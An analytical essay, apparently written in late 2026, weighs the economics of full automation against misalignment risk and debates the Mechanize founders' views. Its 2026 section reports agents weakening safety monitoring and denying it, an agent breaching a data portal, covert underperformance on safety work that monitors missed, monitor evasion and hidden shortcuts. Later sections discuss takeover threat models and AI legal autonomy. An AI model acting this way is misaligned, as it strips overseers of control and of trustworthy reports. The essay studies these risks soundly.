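The American government has already shown it can act quickly. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as a licensing system in practice.

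So governments can react in time, at least when they know about a model. But this reaction gave one government a say over which AI systems the rest of the world could buy, rather than spreading power. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders could not judge how it was using that power.

The American government is not trying to create a balance of power either. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which made some countries grow much faster than others, and describes the administration's plans for American dominance. Those plans include technology exports. Selling AI to everyone can be a way to gain power over the buyers, because a country that runs its hospitals and banks on foreign AI depends on the government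 that licenses it.

Safety can also become an argument for concentrating control. *All Watched Over* (2026), published on Windows on Theory by someone who works on AI safety, accepts that the risks are real but warns against concluding that a government or a single "safety conscious" laboratory must control AI. People have long used threats to justify taking away freedoms, and some of those threats were real, such as the many Soviet spies. Governments that take the dangers of AI seriously will have to limit what companies can do without making themselves impossible to remove from power.

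International competition may make it harder for automation to spread power. Besiroglu suggests that the countries that do best with AI might have norms like those of the United Arab Emirates, which are less liberal but encourage AI deployment, and that other countries might copy them. Erdil adds that this is an illustration, not a firm prediction. If it happened, AI could spread quickly while political power became more concentrated.

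### Bargaining power without work

Most people have some power because others need their work. Workers can strike, and a government that loses the support of its soldiers, officials and taxpayers usually falls. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI will weaken this power, because anyone with money will be able to buy results without paying people to produce them. States and companies would then have less reason to care about people who own nothing. *Extreme power concentration* adds that such states could be more stable than any earlier dictatorship, since their rulers would no longer depend on human supporters.

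The founders of Mechanize are more optimistic. In *Life after work*, Barnett and colleagues argue that even small investments will be enough to live on once wages collapse. They expect the welfare state to support people without investments. Public social spending in developed countries has risen from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent today. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if American output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

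They don't expect the rich to prevent this. They argue that donors cannot reliably buy elections or laws, and that the rich would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if they could. The economist Paul Krugman (2026) sees much more danger in extreme wealth. He thinks wealth and power in America have become highly concentrated since the 1980s, and that an existing oligarchy will steer AI in destructive directions unless there is a political backlash.

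Barnett and colleagues are right that governments support many people whose labour they don't need. Pensioners are the best example, and children gained schooling and legal protection after machines made their work unnecessary. But pensioners vote, and both groups have relatives whose work the economy needs. Past welfare spending therefore doesn't show that rich democracies would still share wealth with people who don't work if hardly anyone worked.

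The founders' comparison with Qatar has a similar weakness, because the comfort of Qatar's citizens does not show that they hold much power. Barnett and colleagues expect people to live like those citizens, who have generous pensions and can retire at 50, with AI in place of the migrants who make up about 94 per cent of the workforce. But the citizens live under a hereditary ruler, and the migrants have even less power, although the country could not do without their labour. Political rights in Qatar come from citizenship and the ruler's decisions more than from work. If the same is true after full automation, people will need secure political rights and a share of the capital before their labour loses its value, because they will have less to bargain with afterwards.

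## The risk of misaligned AI and the case for faster automation

The economic forecasts of broad automation contain almost nothing about misalignment, the danger that AI will have unintended aims. In the growth formulas, an AI worker adds to output as a human worker does, and no variable represents the AI's aims. By these formulas, an economy would grow as fast with AI that was waiting for a chance to take over as with obedient AI, until the AI attempted a takeover.

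The forecasts affect the risk through timing. If full automation of remote work is 20 years away, and no software-only singularity comes first, developers will see many generations of AI before any could overpower humanity. But growth is forecast to become explosive once remote work is automated, so the transition could still be very hurried after years of gradual progress.

### The founders' answer to Yudkowsky and Soares

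The founders of Mechanize argue separately that the danger is small. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues reply to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI trained by methods like today's to acquire preferences that nobody intended or could have predicted. Once the AI was powerful enough, they argue, it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They compare training to evolution, saying that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would love ice cream.

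Barnett and colleagues think the comparison fails because evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They therefore compare gradient descent to a person's upbringing, in which someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will almost certainly condemn it too.

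A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that developers have much cruder control than this suggests, because they choose a measure of error and a simple rule for reducing it, both short enough to fit into DNA, and then see what works. This understates their control, because they also choose the training data, which contains far more information than a genome. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, objects to the example of lending and points out that people raised to condemn extramarital sex sometimes have it anyway. Upbringing predicts people's opinions better than their behaviour under temptation, and no AI system has yet had a realistic opportunity to take over the world.

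Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AI has behaved badly. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test, xAI's Grok praised Hitler, and ChatGPT flattered its users after an update. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are all rare and distinctly human, which suggests that AI has human drives rather than alien ones. S.K. gives a counterexample, a version of ChatGPT that became obsessed with spirals and got users to post about them online.

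Human drives would not be very reassuring anyway. Another commenter on the essay expected a superintelligent human to be dangerous too, since that person would have selfish preferences that others don't share. Barnett and colleagues base their assumption that superintelligent people would be acceptable on Yudkowsky and Soares's support for making humans more intelligent. This works well as an argument against those two writers, but it isn't evidence that superintelligent humans or AIs would be safe.

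Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the theory makes no predictions anyone can test before it is too late. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting. They write that a coworker who brings biscuits to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. S.K. replies that no existing AI could survive independently or take over, so even one that wanted to would gain nothing by trying.

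If S.K. is right, both theories predict good behaviour from weak AI, so observing it supports neither. Yudkowsky and Soares would still need positive evidence that extinction is nearly certain. Lawfare's reviewer calls their book's thesis unproven and lists three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

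Before he co-founded Mechanize, Barnett put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20 per cent, though not at a negligible level. He thought several people at MIRI put it above 80 per cent unless the world paused AI development. He says he formed these views before he had any financial reason to hold them.

### Whether fixing visible faults is enough

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safe the way cars and aeroplanes did, with companies releasing a product, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it in the next version. OpenAI's models became far better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5, although nobody had found a general solution to alignment. Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to gain power gradually, which would give developers time to make such fixes.

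Yudkowsky and Soares think this misses the main difficulty. Commenters quote their explanation, from an online supplement, in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a LessWrong discussion. Suppose you want to know whether your colleague Bob would make a good dictator, so you first make him mock dictator of a town. The test reveals little, because the townspeople can still remove him. Similarly, developers can safely test AI only while it has no real prospect of taking over. Their methods must then work the first time they are used on AI that has one. Gradual progress makes this transition slower but doesn't remove it.

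The alignment researcher who started the discussion replies that there will be many Bobs with growing real power. One might run a town, and a later one might run a province. For disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks people are more likely to see a series of growing failures and ignore them, so that humanity "had many shots and missed them all".

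If developers find and remove nine out of ten faults in each generation of AI and introduce no new ones, only one in 100,000 of the original faults is left after five generations. But if a fault has no visible effect until the AI could successfully resist correction, they won't find it this way, however many generations they correct. They would need another way to detect it, such as reading the model's reasoning.

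One commenter suggests that a model with this kind of fault might briefly consider a takeover, notice that it can't win yet and think no more about it. It could then behave well for as long as it couldn't win, without keeping a plan secret for years.

Commercial pressure also corrects some faults better than others. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* points out that software companies fix errors whose cost they can measure, such as a broken payment page, and neglect many others. A chatbot that insults customers loses money at once, so its developer has a reason to fix it. Commercial pressure might not expose an AI system that intended to take over, because the system would have every reason to keep its customers happy until it acted.

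### Misbehaviour and corrections in 2026

Some of the many faults that developers found in 2026 were of the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One of its agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In two cases OpenAI described later, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

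These incidents fit the founders' expectation that AI will misbehave visibly long before it can cause a catastrophe, but fit less well with the expectation that developers will then understand the cause and remove it.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a more worrying finding. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items on coding tasks presented as research to make AI more capable. On matched tasks presented as safety research, it completed about 10 per cent and did not say that it was holding back. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

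The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which seems more like a human employee's reluctance than an alien motive. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap, so training does not inevitably produce this behaviour. But developers increasingly use AI to make the next generation safe. If it can do that work badly without their noticing, they may lose the ability to correct AI systems when they need it most.

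Hidden faults are also becoming harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. When researchers told recent models to escape from weak simulated test environments, the models more often got past a monitor with access only to their actions.

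Correcting a model can hide a fault, as a mistake at Google shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. Google did notice, and cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

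Other corrections went better. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September after one of them gained limited internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now trains such models without a live connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Rates of cheating also vary widely between models. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Differences this large suggest that developers can greatly reduce a fault that tests can detect.

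The founders were right that companies can fix many of the problems they see. The evidence gives less support to their confidence that companies see enough of them, because several of the year's most important findings concerned behaviour that monitors had missed or models had concealed.

### Losing control without a coup

AI could also gain control of the world through ordinary business. In an interview with Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu suggested that AI would have little reason to seize power violently because it would already be part of the economy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *You Better Mechanize* that AI would then control the economy and own a growing share of its resources. He asks why it would leave the rest to people, or maintain the public goods that people need to survive.

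Jan Kulveit, another critic whom Zvi quotes, calls this danger "gradual disempowerment". People would slowly lose influence as companies and governments handed decisions to AI because it made better ones. Kulveit thinks automating the whole economy as soon as possible without a solution to this problem is as unwise as building superintelligence without a plan for alignment.

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, considers AI agents that have their own goals and are better than people at everything. People get what they want by earning wages, investing, forming alliances and persuading others. Grace argues that if AI is so much better that nobody will hire a human, it will probably be better at investing and politics too. People would then lose their other ways of protecting their interests along with their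 jobs, and might eventually lose the resources they need to live.

Grace accepts that either disaster could happen without the other. AI that cared about people could take every job and still look after them, and a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone while they still had jobs. Her argument therefore depends on AI having its own aims. If AI did exactly what its owners wanted, unemployed people would lose power to those owners. But her argument doesn't depend on a software-only singularity, a secret plan or a sudden attack.

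Broad automation may even make this danger worse. If a company used AI only for research, people would still run the shops, courts and power stations. In the founders' scenario, AI does that work too, and people would find it hard to take back after a generation in which nobody had learned to do it.

### Legal rights for AI systems

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI systems a reason to cooperate even if their aims differ from ours. Barnett expects that AI agents able to plan and act independently will appear before any that could take over the world, and that some of them will be misaligned. If their owners can delete or alter them at any time, misaligned agents have good reason to hide their aims and try to escape. If they could own property, make contracts and bring claims in court, they could pursue their aims openly. In his example, an AI of roughly human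 ability that wants as many paperclips as possible would do better to earn money and buy them than to steal them and risk deletion.

The idea comes from an article by Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, who use game theory to argue that these basic rights would let people and AI make many small deals that benefit both. Since violence would destroy the value of future trade, peace could become the best strategy for each side. Barnett regards such rights as an addition to technical controls on AI, not a replacement.

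Suppose an AI system cares only about its own goal. With rights, it values a lifetime of trade at 100 and a successful takeover at 1,000, and it would get nothing from a failed attempt. Rebellion is then the better choice only if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. Without rights, the system might value a lifetime of obedience at just 1, and rebellion would be the better choice at any chance above 0.1 per cent. Rights therefore make a weak system safer, but they would not deter one that was 95 per cent sure of winning.

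Steven Byrnes made a similar objection in the comments. He argues that some AI will benefit from breaking the law, wherever its limits are set. An AI system that can't fall ill might gain from secretly starting a pandemic, even with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. Byrnes thinks most people don't even look for such plans because they want to fit in, a desire AI may not share. Barnett replied that people mostly behave well because societies have developed rules that make cheating unprofitable, so rational AI in similar circumstances should behave well too.

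Barnett's reply seems right about AI that operates among equals and can expect punishment, but it applies less to AI that is much more capable than the police. Byrnes adds that people would have less and less to offer in trade, so the terms of any bargain would get worse for them.

Even peaceful trade could transfer control to AI. Suppose AI systems own 10 per cent of the world's wealth and increase it by 10 per cent a year, while people's wealth grows by 5 per cent because they spend more of their income. After about 95 years, AI would own 90 per cent. People would be about 100 times richer, but they would control only a tenth of the world's resources.

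Barnett might not see this as a disaster. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he questions whether preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal. We let children grow up and become powerful, and he sees no reason to treat an AI with a similar kind of mind differently just because it isn't biological. In *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, he favours giving AI legal autonomy over merely protecting it from harm. Better forecasts would therefore not fully resolve his disagreement with critics, because part of it is about values.

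### What slow progress would change

The table shows which conclusions about safety depend on slow, broad progress.

| Conclusion | If progress is slow and broad | If one company's AI improves very fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can repair faults that show | They have many generations in which to do so | They have few chances, or none |
| Tests of weak AI cannot show what it would do if it could win | Still true | Still true |
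| Training shapes AI's aims more directly than evolution shaped ours | Equally true or false | Equally true or false |
| AI gains more from trade than from rebellion | Likely to hold for years | May never hold |
| People could lose control through the economy | A central danger | A takeover might come first |

Slow progress helps most with repairing faults, and it also gives researchers time to invent better ways of detecting hidden ones. But nobody can count on slow progress, since even Erdil does not rule out a software-only singularity, which would remove most of the time for correction.

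### Whether full automation is inevitable

The founders also argue that nobody can prevent full automation, so it would be better to speed it up. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They argue that physical limits and economic incentives lead every civilisation to roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order.

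Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for making aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Similarly, OpenAI trained GPT-4 only about two years after enough computing power became available.

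Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent exceptions. The United States could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were good substitutes, but they think AI, like nuclear weapons, has no good substitute. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so its absence so far proves little. They also expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them, because a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone there.

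*Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, compares this view to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to keep people in work. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and that the Romans' recipe for concrete disappeared for almost two thousand years. His best modern example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised it for years while it was uncompetitive, and it became cheap as production grew. He wants similar support for AI that assists people, including systems that each serve a single user and powerful tools for narrow scientific problems.

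Drago also calls the founders' theory unfalsifiable, a charge they soon made against Yudkowsky and Soares. If a society doesn't use a technology, the founders can always say that its advantages were too small or too slow to appear. Drago has a point, although the theory does predict that no technology with quick and overwhelming advantages will stay unused for long.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a technology rarely depends on one person. Without Bell, the world would still have had telephones in the 1870s. But nobody was trying to prevent telephones, aluminium or, outside wartime, jet engines, so these cases can't show what a determined effort to delay a technology would achieve. Drago's examples are weak for a different reason, which is that the wheel and concrete did eventually spread, and subsidies for solar power did not abolish coal. Together, the examples suggest that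 societies have a lot of influence over when a technology arrives and what comes with it, but less over whether it arrives.

### Whether to hurry

Even if full automation were certain, that alone would not justify bringing it forward. Death is inevitable, but doctors still try to postpone it. If a risky event is inevitable, preparing for it becomes more important. Barnett and colleagues therefore need their separate argument that full automation is desirable, which rests on material abundance and on medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today.

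This argument has force because delay would also mean deaths that AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the 8 billion alive. If AI ended all deaths on the day it arrived, bringing it forward by a year would save about that many people. If only people alive today counted, this would justify raising the chance of human extinction by at most 0.75 percentage points. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the limit would be 0.075 points. Counting reductions in pain and poverty would raise these limits, while giving any weight to future generations would lower them, perhaps enormously.

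No one can measure risk this precisely. Zvi reports that Erdil and Besiroglu themselves said they were unsure whether faster AI makes a good outcome more or less likely. They suggested caring mostly about people alive today, since nobody can predict the distant effects of their actions. This position is consistent, but uncertainty is also a reason to wait, because a society can speed up later if it learns that AI is safe but may have no chance to correct the mistake of going too fast.

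The founders' case for speed also conflicts with their case for safety. They expect AI to become safe because companies will have time to find and repair its faults, but their own company, Mechanize, exists to shorten that time. If Mechanize brought full automation forward by only a week, the lives saved would shrink about as much as the added risk, so having little influence would not make the benefits outweigh the risks if they otherwise didn't. Drago adds that people remain responsible for their choices even when incentives push everyone the same way.

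In an essay that Drago quotes, Barnett also acknowledged that humans could eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that AI might then be bad for human welfare. Drago asks how people who could not earn enough to eat would pay for life-extending treatments.

The type of automation matters as well as its speed. When Mechanize launched, the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed it as a possible step towards specialised AI and away from general superintelligence. Richard Ngo, another critic quoted by Zvi, answered that Mechanize's product was one of the least specialised he had ever heard a company pitch. The ability to carry out long projects, coordinate with others and pursue goals without clear criteria is useful in almost every job, and would be just as useful to an AI system trying to escape control. Faster progress on AI that reads scans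 or designs proteins would bring some of the medical benefits with much less of this risk.

Zvi thinks the decision to speed up automation depends mainly on how far away superintelligence is. If it won't arrive until about 2045, he accepts that speeding up practical automation could make sense, because people would enjoy the benefits for years first. If it is close, moving faster mostly reduces the time to prepare. The case for speed has weakened since the founders first made it, because Nvidia's revenue has grown faster than Erdil expected and several forecasters now expect automated AI research sooner than they did in 2025.
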